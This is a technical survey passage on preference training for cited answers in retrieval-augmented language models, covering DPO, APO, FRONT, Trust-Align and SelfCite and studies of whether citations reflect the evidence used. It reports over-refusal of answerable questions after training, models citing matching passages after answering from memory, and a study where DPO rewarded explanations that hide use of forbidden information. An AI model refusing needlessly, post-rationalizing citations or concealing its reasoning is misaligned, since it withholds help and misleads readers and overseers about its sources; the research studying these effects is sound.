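WebGPT trained a reward model on people's comparisons and then trained the language model against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) merges the two steps. For a prompt *x* (here a question with its passages), a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

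L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes answer *y*
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy from before DPO
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)
- β sets how closely the model has to stay to the frozen copy

This is WebGPT's formula for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Take a model that earns as much reward *r* as possible, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the copy. Its probabilities are

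π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer becomes e^10 times more likely and the rejected one e^10 times less likely. In a 100-token answer, this takes a change of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

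Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a good answer, and it weights a citation number no more than the word "the". Training on a pair of preferred and rejected answers can isolate the citation. Suppose the two answers are identical except for the last marker, which cites passage 2 in the preferred answer and passage 3 in the rejected one. The text before the marker cancels out of the loss, so the model learns only which passage to cite. If the answers also differ in length or style, the model may learn those differences instead.

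The loss depends only on the gap between the good and bad answers, so it can fall even when the good answer becomes less likely, as long as the bad answer's likelihood drops more. The pairs are usually fixed in advance, whereas PPO scores the model's current outputs. The DPO paper reports that DPO does at least as well as PPO with almost no tuning, but leaves open what over-optimizing a reward would look like in DPO.

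### APO: one damaged sentence at a time

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced Automatic Preference Optimization (APO) in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built AttributionBench.) They first fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 6,330 cited answers from existing collections, including the 2023 search-engine audit. The model then answered about 27,000 questions, and a released Self-RAG model judged whether each cited passage was relevant and supported the sentence that cited it.

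For each suitable sentence, the fine-tuned model writes a good version from the supporting passages and a bad version with one of four errors:

- *Irrelevant source:* the model writes the sentence from passages that don't help with the question.
- *Fabrication:* the prompt tells the model to ignore the evidence.
- *Mistaken synthesis:* the prompt tells it to mix up the people, things and relationships in the passages.
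- *Omission:* the prompt tells it to drop important points. In one example, a list of ingredients for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich loses the jelly.

This produced 95,263 pairs. Both versions in a pair continue the same earlier sentences, so the model learns which sentence should come next. The loss averages these comparisons over the sentences of an answer. At fixed intervals, the researchers fine-tuned the model again on the original cited answers to limit overfitting.

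| Training of Llama-2-13B | Expected short answers found, ASQA | Citation F1, ASQA | Citation F1, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,330 cited answers | 36.6% | 63.5 | 18.2 |
| + imitation of the preferred sentences only | 29.0% | 61.4 | 32.5 |
| + pairs, one comparison per answer | 38.9% | 67.1 | not reported |
| + pairs, sentence by sentence (APO) | 40.5% | 71.2 | 25.2 |

On ASQA, training on the good sentences alone made the model slightly worse, while training on the pairs improved both its citations and its content. On ELI5, imitation gave much better citations than APO, but the share of expected claims in the answers fell from 13.0% to 10.6%.

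Li and colleagues also tried three other preference losses on ASQA and got citation F1 scores between 70.5 and 70.9. KTO, which needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, scored 70.5. This suggests that having bad examples matters more than pairing each one with a good one.

Some of APO's score may come from post-processing rather than training. Once an answer is finished, a program gives each uncited sentence the citations of the next cited one. This step can raise recall by itself, and none of the ablations removes it.

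### FRONT: answers from a weaker model

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* presents FRONT, a system from the team that later built START. Its model copies relevant quotes from the passages before writing the cited answer. After fine-tuning on about 8,000 ChatGPT answers, the model followed this format, but its answers didn't always agree with its quotes.

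The preference pairs address that problem. Both answers in a pair start with the same correct quotes. ChatGPT wrote the preferred answer, which passed a filter for support, and Llama-2-7B, prompted with a few examples, wrote the rejected one. The shared quotes cancel out of the loss, so the model learns only how to continue from them.

Training Llama-2-7B on the pairs raised citation F1 from 67.4 to 73.6 on ASQA, from 46.2 to 56.9 on ELI5 and from 22.5 to 24.8 on QAMPARI. On ASQA and ELI5, this was at least twice the gain from adding the quotes. The content changed little, with slightly more of the expected answers on ASQA and slightly fewer of the expected claims on ELI5. Citation quality declined as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, probably because a high β kept the model too close to its earlier, inconsistent answers.

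### Trust-Align: when to refuse

APO and FRONT don't teach a model what to do when the passages lack the answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, made refusal part of both the training and the test. They call a question answerable if the passages support at least one of the claims in the reference answer. Their measure, Trust-Score, is the average of three parts:

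- *Grounded refusal* is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones.
- *Answer correctness* counts how many of the expected claims found in the passages also appear in the answer. Claims from the model's memory earn nothing if the passages don't contain them. The score combines an average over the questions the model answered with an average over all answerable questions.
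- *Citation F1* follows ALCE, but covers only the questions that the model answered.

The last part, citation F1, is not enough on its own. When prompted to refuse if necessary, Llama-3-8B got a citation F1 of 86.5 but answered only 14 of 948 ASQA questions. Its Trust-Score was 39.4 because the other two parts penalise needless refusals.

To make the training data, called Trust-Align, Song and colleagues combined about 10,000 questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages, giving about 70,000 prompts. For answerable prompts, GPT-4 joins the known claims into a preferred answer, and a program cites a small set of passages that covers them. For unanswerable ones, the preferred answer is a fixed refusal. The rejected answers come from a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the same question sets, which made at least one error on 40,985 prompts:

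| Error in the rejected answer | Number of answers (they overlap) | What the preferred answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Answers although the passages lack the answer | 13,067 | Refuses |
| Refuses although the passages contain an answer | 8,786 | Answers with citations |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 | Cites only as many passages as the claims need |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 | Cites passages that contain the claims |
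| Missing or wrong claims | 14,783 | Gives the claims found in the passages |

The program ranks these answers by severity and keeps the worse half, which leaves about 19,000 pairs.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

With Llama-3-8B, Trust-Align beat FRONT's Trust-Score by 12.6 points on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5. Much of that lead comes from refusal, which FRONT never learned. The next table separates the two kinds of question, using percentages calculated from the paper's overall answer rates and refusal scores.

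| Llama-3-8B trained with | ASQA: answerable answered / unanswerable refused | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1% |
| Trust-Align, preferred answers only | 80% / 51% | 53% / 88% | 49% / 83% |
| Trust-Align, pairs | 68% / 65% | 50% / 89% | 35% / 90% |

After training on the pairs, the model refused about two thirds of the answerable ELI5 questions. Compared with training it to imitate the preferred answers, training on the pairs made it refuse more questions, both answerable and unanswerable, but hardly improved its ability to tell them apart. The effect varied between models. After DPO, Llama-3.2-3B answered more questions of both kinds on ASQA. Across nine models and three datasets, DPO improved the refusal score in only 17 of 27 cases.

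The citation gains are more consistent. DPO raised citation F1 in 25 of the 27 cases, and models skipping hard questions can't explain all of these gains. Llama-3.2-3B answered more ASQA questions after DPO (78%) than after imitation alone (68%), and its citation F1 still rose from 75.6 to 84.2.

The training data has to include refusals, though. When Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from it, Llama-3-8B answered every question on ASQA, and its citation F1 was 81.4 instead of 88.3.

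Models with nearly the same Trust-Score can behave very differently. On ExpertQA, Llama-3-8B with Trust-Align scored 54.9 and GPT-4 scored 54.7. By the same calculation as in the table, GPT-4 answered 90% of the answerable questions and refused 36% of the unanswerable ones, while the Llama model answered 38% and refused 93%. A medical service might prefer the Llama model, but most people using a search engine would probably prefer GPT-4.

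The label "unanswerable" is also doubtful, especially on ELI5, where it covers 793 of 1,000 questions. The expected claims there can be incomplete. For a question about why burns blister, they omit the human answer's point that blisters protect the skin underneath from infection. If a passage made only that point, the question would count as unanswerable, and the model would lose marks for a reasonable answer. A model trained on such labels can learn to refuse when it has useful evidence. (Refusal can also become a way to exploit a reward, which a later section covers.)

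### Do the rejected answers resemble real mistakes?

| System | Who writes the rejected text | Unit of comparison | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO | The fine-tuned model itself, mostly with instructions to make an error | One sentence | 95,263 |
| FRONT | Llama-2-7B, prompted to answer well | An answer after identical quotes | About 8,000 |
| Trust-Align | A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, trying to answer well | A whole answer | About 19,000 |

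APO gives the most control over the errors in rejected answers, but its errors are also the most artificial. A model told to ignore all the evidence makes a cruder mistake than one that misreads a detail, and misreading a detail was the most common citation error in the earlier LLaMA-2 study. Li and colleagues examined 50 faulty ASQA answers from the trained model and classified 48% of the errors as fabrication, 26% as wrong attribution, 19% as omission and 7% as mistaken synthesis. Removing the fabrication pairs from training lowered citation F1 from 71.2 to 67.3, while removing the synthesis pairs made no difference. The artificial errors therefore seem to help most when they match a common real one. However, the TRUE classifier selected the 50 answers, so the subtle errors it tends to miss are probably underrepresented.

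FRONT's rejected answers contain natural mistakes, but they come from a much weaker model than the one being trained. Prompted Llama-2-7B, which wrote them, had a citation F1 of only 17.6 on ASQA, compared with 67.4 for the fine-tuned model that learned from them. The fine-tuned model had presumably already stopped making many of these mistakes. The pairs still helped, so rejected answers don't need to match the model's current mistakes closely. The pairs may also have taught the model to write more like ChatGPT in ways unrelated to citations.

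Trust-Align's rejected answers come closest to real mistakes, at least for Llama-2-7B. The other eight models in the comparison learned from Llama-2-7B's errors rather than their own. Keeping the most severe errors also makes the rejected answers less typical, but this doesn't seem to hurt performance. Llama-3-8B got a higher Trust-Score on QAMPARI and ELI5 when trained with only the worst quarter of the faulty answers than with the worst half.

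Song and colleagues also tested whether the training pairs for each type of error were necessary. On ASQA, removing the pairs about citations lowered Llama-2-7B's citation F1 from 83.9 to 81.5. Removing the pairs about refusals lowered it to 81.9, and removing those about missing or wrong claims lowered it to 81.2. This suggests that the pairs about other errors also helped the model cite.

They then compared their pairs with ones in which GPT-4 corrects a faulty answer with as few changes as possible. These pairs come close to the ideal of differing only in the error, but training on them gave a lower Trust-Score (66.2 against 67.5 on ASQA, and 40.6 against 44.8 on ELI5). GPT-4's corrections may have contained mistakes, so this doesn't show that small differences are a bad idea. SelfCite, covered in a later section, also trains on pairs. Its test with artificially shifted citations as the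 rejected examples failed.

All three papers use TRUE to score citations in the main test. The risk of circularity is greatest for Trust-Align, which also used TRUE to help decide which training questions were answerable and which citations were faulty. APO and FRONT used other classifiers to build their training data.

### Later preference training

Work from 2025 keeps DPO or a similar method but changes the preference pairs. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) trains its answer writer in three rounds, ordered from easy to hard. The preferred answers make full use of the relevant document in the first round, are robust to noisy documents in the second, and cite correctly without irrelevant sources in the third. Separating the rounds makes it clearer what each pair should teach, although a later round could undo some of what the model learned earlier.

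*SCIRGC* (2025) generates the sentences that one scientific paper uses to cite another. Its training pairs always prefer a high-quality human sentence to the fine-tuned model's own. The rejected text therefore resembles what the model writes, but the model's sentence is rejected even when it is accurate. These pairs could teach academic style, one of the paper's stated aims, more than accuracy.

*RPO* (2025) has the model answer each question with and without retrieved passages. One part of its training data consists of questions that the model gets wrong from memory but right with passages that contain the known answer. The preferred response in each pair is the one that matches the known answer, so no model has to judge citations. These pairs train the model to use what it retrieves, but not to cite the passage it used.

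*VeriCite* (2025), which adds verification to cited answers, still uses APO as one of its four baselines.

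## Whether a correct citation shows the evidence the model used

Nearly all the rewards described so far score how well a source supports a statement. They don't check whether the model got the statement from that source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, treat these as separate properties and try to measure the second. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

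- the cited document is one of those in the model's prompt
- the document supports the claim (this is correctness)
- the document had a causal effect on the claim

A faithful citation is therefore always correct, but a correct one can be unfaithful. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answers from memory and cites document 1 because it matches, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it answers from memory and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is incorrect. Wallat and colleagues call the last two cases *post-rationalization*, where the model already has an answer and then finds a passage that seems to fit. A reader can't tell the first two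 cases apart because the text is identical.

Other papers use "faithful" differently. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, which only makes the citation correct.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, and the test had four steps:

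1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. A program copies the cited words, usually about four tokens, to the end of another document. Here it added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again with the altered document among its passages.
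4. If the same words appear in the new answer, the program checks whether the model now cites the altered document for them.

The reasoning is that a model shouldn't cite irrelevant text when the answer stays the same. In this example, Command R+ cited the Nixon passage as well as the two original passages.

| Document that received the words | Statements that reappeared | Altered document cited | Share |
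|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the answer hadn't cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. That figure comes from the second row and covers only cases where someone had planted the words, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

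The planted words might have turned some documents into real evidence. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document. In the second group, the model produced the statement in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had all the documents it originally cited. They conclude that most altered documents don't contain the statement. But 111 of 273 is low for genuine sources, which suggests that the model's answers vary a good deal with any change to the prompt.

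The test shows that adding a few stray words to a passage can lead a model to cite it, but it can't show where the answer came from. A model could read Weathers's name in passage 1, use it, and then cite every passage that contains the name. Its citation of passage 1 would be faithful, even though it also cited the Nixon passage without using it. Command R+ cites three documents per statement on average, so it may well do this. The test also assumes that the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues say they would have to look inside the model to verify that.

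### A repeat with search agents

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other teams had built from it using reinforcement learning. All four models had to answer from five fixed passages and give exactly one citation per sentence, so a model could cite an altered passage only by dropping its original citation. The program added four words from the answer to a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the original Qwen model cited an article about Heath Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

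Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, which the first study lacked, to measure how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words. In their main test it almost never would, because the unaltered prompt reproduces the original answer. The control matters more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited such passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them. The researchers had picked passages that the model already cited, so the 79% to 90% figure doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

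The table gives the share of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage in the main test.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The only statistically clear difference between an agent and the original model is R-Search's three-point increase on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also tested the agents outside their usual setting, where they choose their own searches.

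These agents probably didn't learn to cite faithfully, since their rewards depended on the final answer (and, for R-Search, on the search steps) and never on citations. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in which an agent can guess the answer from memory, search only to confirm it, and still earn a high reward.

The 57% for Command R+ and the 14% for Qwen aren't comparable, because Command R+ could add a citation without dropping one. Neither study measures the effect of citation training, because Khan and Bhuyan's agents had no citation reward and Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ only after its training. A direct test would repeat the planted-word test on the same model before and after training it on a citation reward such as ALCE's.

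Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. Once planted, the words are in the passage, and the model is instructed to answer from the passages. The cartoon summary already mentions the Joker, so with the four extra words it comes fairly close to stating the claim. They didn't check by hand how many cases are like this.

They suggest using the test in training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. They haven't tried it. One risk is that the model would just learn to ignore fragments at the end of a passage, where their program always puts them.

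### Changing the evidence and looking inside

Another approach is to change the fact in the cited document. If document 1 is edited to say that Hamburg is the capital of Germany, and the model still answers "Berlin" and cites document 1, the answer presumably came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) bases its test on this kind of substitution. However, the false document conflicts with the model's memory, and a model may treat a passage differently when the two agree, as they usually do.

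van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead. They ran each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how far this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

score = (D_patched − D_unrelated) / (D_supporting − D_unrelated)

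*D* is the model's raw score for the opening bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. A result of 1 means the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means they had no effect.

When the model was asked "What is the capital of Uganda?", an important signal was at the word "Uganda" in the question, where the model seemed to record that the document mentioned the same country. Swapping that signal between two runs with the same question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by using a shallow matching rule that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

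This fits the planting results, but those come from one small model given a single short document at a time. The experiments didn't trace how the model produces its answer, so they don't show how much the two processes overlap. The unrelated documents were random facts of the same form, so matching the name was apparently enough to tell them from the related ones. A document about Uganda that doesn't name the capital would be a harder test.

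### What a classifier or judge can see

In the Berlin example, an entailment model gets document 1 and the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" whether the answering model read that fact or remembered it, and the reward is 1 either way. An LLM judge may also get the question and the other passages, but these are the same in both cases. A more accurate rater wouldn't help, because nothing it receives shows whether the model read the fact or remembered it.

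Citation recall even favours post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name its memory as the source. But an uncited sentence gets no credit for recall, so training on that score rewards the model for finding and citing a passage that agrees with its memory.

Some training data has the same bias. START's first examples pair answers written from memory with documents written afterwards, and in AGREE the classifier chose the citations after the answer was complete. Models that imitate these examples learn which passages match a sentence. They may also use the passages to write their answers, but the examples don't require it.

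Questions that the model can't answer from memory are an exception, because a correct answer has to come mostly from the passages. RPO selects some of its training questions by this criterion. A citation reward would probably do more to encourage the model to really use its sources on obscure or recent facts than on well-known ones, though the experiments above don't test this.

### Who needs a faithful citation

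A correct citation may be enough for someone who only wants to check a claim. A student who needs the date of a treaty can find it on the cited page, and doesn't need to know whether the model could have given the date without that page. People also remember facts first and look up the references later, which is acceptable if the references are right. Onweller and colleagues likewise audited only what a reader can check without knowing how the model works.

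This argument assumes that the reader opens the source and understands it. In law and medicine, many readers can't judge a document, so they trust an answer because of who published the source. An unfaithful citation then gives a publisher's authority to a claim the model made from memory. A model that already has an answer may also leave out documents that disagree, although faithful citations can be cherry-picked too.

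Someone who wants to predict or audit the model's behaviour needs to know whether it used the source it cites, not only whether the citation is correct. Suppose a journal retracts a study that a hospital's system has often cited, and the hospital wants to know which answers depended on it. If the model learned the study's conclusion in training, deleting the study from the system's sources may change only the citation.

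*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model's correct citations did not match the documents that influenced its output. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that a benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. This is a single case, and the researchers counted a document as influential even if removing it changed only the citations. Removing documents one at a time can also understate their importance, because if two contain the same fact, the model can still get it from the other when one is removed.

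### Explanations written for a reward model

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) found that training against a text-only reward can make a model's chain-of-thought explanations less faithful. In these explanations, the model writes out reasoning steps with its answer. The experiments don't involve citations.

In the first task, Math Book, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved algebra problems using a prompt that included the solution and an instruction not to use it. In BiasQA, it chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone's profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues also ran each prompt with the solution or the profession replaced. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the prompt contained the original solution or profession, and the explanation didn't mention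 using it.

A reward model then ranked ten responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO. The reward model received only the prompt and the response. It tended to give high scores to correct answers and lower scores to those that admitted breaking the rule, so a model could score higher by using the solution without mentioning it.

The remedy was to give the reward model information about what caused the answer. If the answer changed when the researchers removed the forbidden information, a program added a confession to the response before scoring. A stricter version did this only when the original answer was correct or stereotypical and the new one wasn't. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the larger of two reward models.

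| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| DPO, ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| DPO, confession whenever the answer changed | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| DPO, stricter version | 23.6 | 12.3 |

Ordinary DPO didn't always do harm. With the smaller reward model, the BiasQA figure fell slightly, from 13.7% to 13.2%. The remedy lowered the percentage in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO, but the gains on Math Book were small. It also needs a version of the prompt without the forbidden information, which is easy to make for these two tasks but could be hard for others.

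A citation reward has the same limitation, but while the model in these experiments gained by hiding something it had used, a model trained to cite gains by naming something it may not have used. The remedy applies more directly to citations, because a program can remove a cited passage and measure how much less likely the model's statement becomes. *SelfCite* (2025) bases its reward on this kind of test.

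## SelfCite: a reward from removing the cited text

One way to measure how much a model's sentence depends on a passage is to delete the passage and see how much less likely the model is to generate the sentence. This requires only the model's own probabilities, with no entailment model, judge or human label. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used such deletions to trace already generated text back to its sources. A few months later, *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them to compute a training reward.

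### ContextCite

ContextCite starts from a statement that a model has already written about a document.

1. For each sentence of the document, the program decides at random whether to keep or delete it. The list *v* has a 1 for every kept sentence and a 0 for every deleted one.
2. The model receives the shortened document, and the program records the probability *f*(*v*) that the model would write the same statement again.
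3. After a few dozen repetitions, the program fits a linear formula to the results:

log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_d·v_d

The weight w_i estimates how much sentence *i* contributed to the statement. The left side uses log-odds because a sum of weights can fall below 0 or above 1, outside the range of a probability.

One of the paper's examples is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, based on 98 sentences. Deleting them one at a time would take 98 runs, but ContextCite needed only 32. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example it depended on two, and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of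 their separate effects. The linear formula assumes that effects add up in this way, so it fits less well when either of two sentences would have been enough to support the statement.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this *contributive* attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, as opposed to *corroborative* attribution, which finds text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the false statement, but ContextCite should still identify the sentence the model misread.

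The repeated runs make the method slow for everyday use. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes learning once how to predict the effects of deletions from the model's attention weights, so that attributing each new answer takes little compute. SelfCite instead trains the model to write citations that do well in a deletion test.

### Probability drop and probability hold

Let *r* be a statement in the answer, *C* the whole document and *E* the sentences that the statement cites. Chuang and colleagues use two scores:

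- Probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- Probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

A large drop means the statement becomes much less likely without the cited sentences, so they are necessary. A hold near or above zero means the statement stays likely when the model sees only the cited sentences, so they are sufficient. The prompt always includes the question and the earlier part of the answer.

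The reward is the sum of the two. The term log p(r | C) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The program therefore needs only two probabilities for each possible citation. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What the model sees | Log-probability of the statement |
|---|---|
| The whole document | −10 |
| Only the cited sentences | −12 |
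| The document without the cited sentences | −30 |
| No document | −35 |

The drop is −10 − (−30) = 20, the hold is −12 − (−10) = −2, and the reward is 18. The statement is therefore e^18 (about 66 million) times more likely given only the cited sentences than given only the rest of the text. This ratio is so large because it is the product of the ratios for each token. In a statement of 20 tokens, each token would be about 2.5 times more likely on average.

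### Why the formula favours citing everything

If the model cites the whole document, *E* equals *C*, nothing remains after the deletion, and the reward is −10 − (−35) = 25. This is higher than the precise citation's reward of 18. A statement with no citation gets −35 − (−10) = −25.

More generally, adding one more sentence *s* to the citation changes the reward by

[log p(r | E with s) − log p(r | E)] + [log p(r | C without E) − log p(r | C without E and s)]

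The reward rises whenever *s* makes the statement even a little more likely, and the formula has no penalty for the extra length. Even a sentence that only introduces the right name can increase the reward. But the reward doesn't always favor longer citations, because unrelated sentences can distract the model and lower it, as in an example on the *SelfCite* project page.

Repeated facts cause a related problem. Suppose the document contains the key fact twice and the model cites one copy. The statement might have a log-probability of −12 given only that copy and −11 given the rest of the document, which still contains the other copy. The reward is then −12 − (−11) = −1, although the citation would satisfy a reader. Citing both copies might give a reward of −11 − (−30) = 19.

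*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) has a way to tell such pairs apart. It trains a model to collect evidence from a long text and link related pieces. With V as the value of a set of evidence *F*, the score for linking pieces *i* and *j* is

V(F) − V(F without i) − V(F without j) + V(F without i and j)

If the answer needs both pieces, the four values might be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the link scores 1. If either piece is enough, the values might be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the link scores −1, which the reward sets to zero. SelfCite has no such term. It excludes any citation longer than 384 tokens, unless the citation is a single sentence.

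### Picking the best of ten citations

SelfCite starts from LongCite-8B, which had already learned to cite sentences by training on synthetic data from GLM-4. The model first writes a complete answer, then generates ten alternatives for each citation. The program inserts the alternative with the highest reward. The statements don't change, so the answer is as accurate as before. On average, only 4.8 of the ten alternatives were distinct, even with settings that encourage variety.

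In one example, the model summarised a report on privacy law in a statement that drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306, but it first cited 303, 305 and 306. The program replaced this citation with the correct one, although the rewards were close (0.578 against 0.547).

Chuang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the same alternatives. Recall, precision and F1 are for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, while citation length is averaged over all five datasets in the benchmark.

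| How the program chooses | Recall | Precision | F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original citation | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Most probable citation | 62.7 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Longest citation | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Probability drop only | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Probability hold only | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Full reward | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
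| Full reward, no length cap | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

Longer citations explain only part of the gain. With a stricter cap of 256 tokens, citations were almost as short as the originals (84.5 tokens) and F1 was still 66.4. Removing the cap made citations about 30% longer but lowered F1 by less than a point. The program can only choose among ten citations that the model already tends to write, which rarely cover the whole document, but training is not restricted to such citations.

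### Training on the chosen citations

Best-of-10 sampling is slow because it repeats the selection for every answer. Chuang and colleagues therefore built preference pairs from 2,000 of LongCite's documents and questions. In each pair, the answer with the selected citations is preferred to the same answer with its original citations.

They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024. Its loss is

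L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, so SimPO compares the average log-probability per token. The preferred answer has to score higher by a margin γ. Unlike DPO, SimPO needs no frozen copy of the model, and the memory this saves let the researchers train on inputs of up to 25,600 tokens. But nothing in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point.

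The next table gives citation F1 and average citation length on LongBench-Cite, the LongCite project's benchmark. The right-hand column is for a model that was never trained on GLM-4's citations.

| Stage | Start from LongCite-8B | Start from ContextCite's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before SelfCite | 73.8 (83.5 tokens) | 65.7 (83.0 tokens) |
| Best-of-10 | 77.5 (93.4) | 67.3 (80.4) |
| SimPO | 77.9 (105.7) | 69.9 (90.2) |
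| SimPO, then best-of-10 | 79.1 (94.7) | 71.5 (87.4) |

SimPO thus achieved the full gain of best-of-10 without the extra sampling. The 0.4-point difference between the two is too small to mean much, since LongCite-8B scored 72.0 in its developers' test and 73.8 when Chuang and colleagues repeated the test. SimPO hardly changed the quality of the answers, which GPT-4o scored at 69.6 before training and 69.8 after.

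Anthropic's Claude Citations, a commercial service built on a much larger model, scored 81.3. Its lead over SelfCite came mainly from DuReader, a Chinese question set, where it scored 93.2 and SelfCite scored 80.3. SelfCite scored higher on two of the other four sets.

For the right-hand column, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered LongCite's questions itself, and ContextCite picked the citations with 256 deletions per answer. The researchers discarded answers in which more than 30% of the statements had no sufficiently influential source, then fine-tuned Llama on the remaining 11,000. The final score of 71.5 is close to LongCite-8B's, so deletions can replace most of what a large commercial model contributed to the citations. But fine-tuning lowered the answer score from 71.7 to 64.6, and SimPO didn't restore it. Chuang and colleagues think this is probably because they left out the general instruction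 examples in LongCite's training data.

The method still uses some annotations after fine-tuning. When a training document was too long, the program first cut the sentences farthest from those cited in LongCite's data, so GLM-4's citations affected which text remained in the model's input.

### Length balancing

The selected citations are slightly longer than the originals, so a model can learn from the pairs that longer is better. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues made both answers in a pair cite the same number of sentences. If the rejected answer cited fewer, the program added random citations from 5 to 10 sentences away. If it cited more, the program removed some at random.

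| Training of LongCite-8B | HotpotQA precision | HotpotQA F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| SimPO with length balancing | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| SimPO without length balancing | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |

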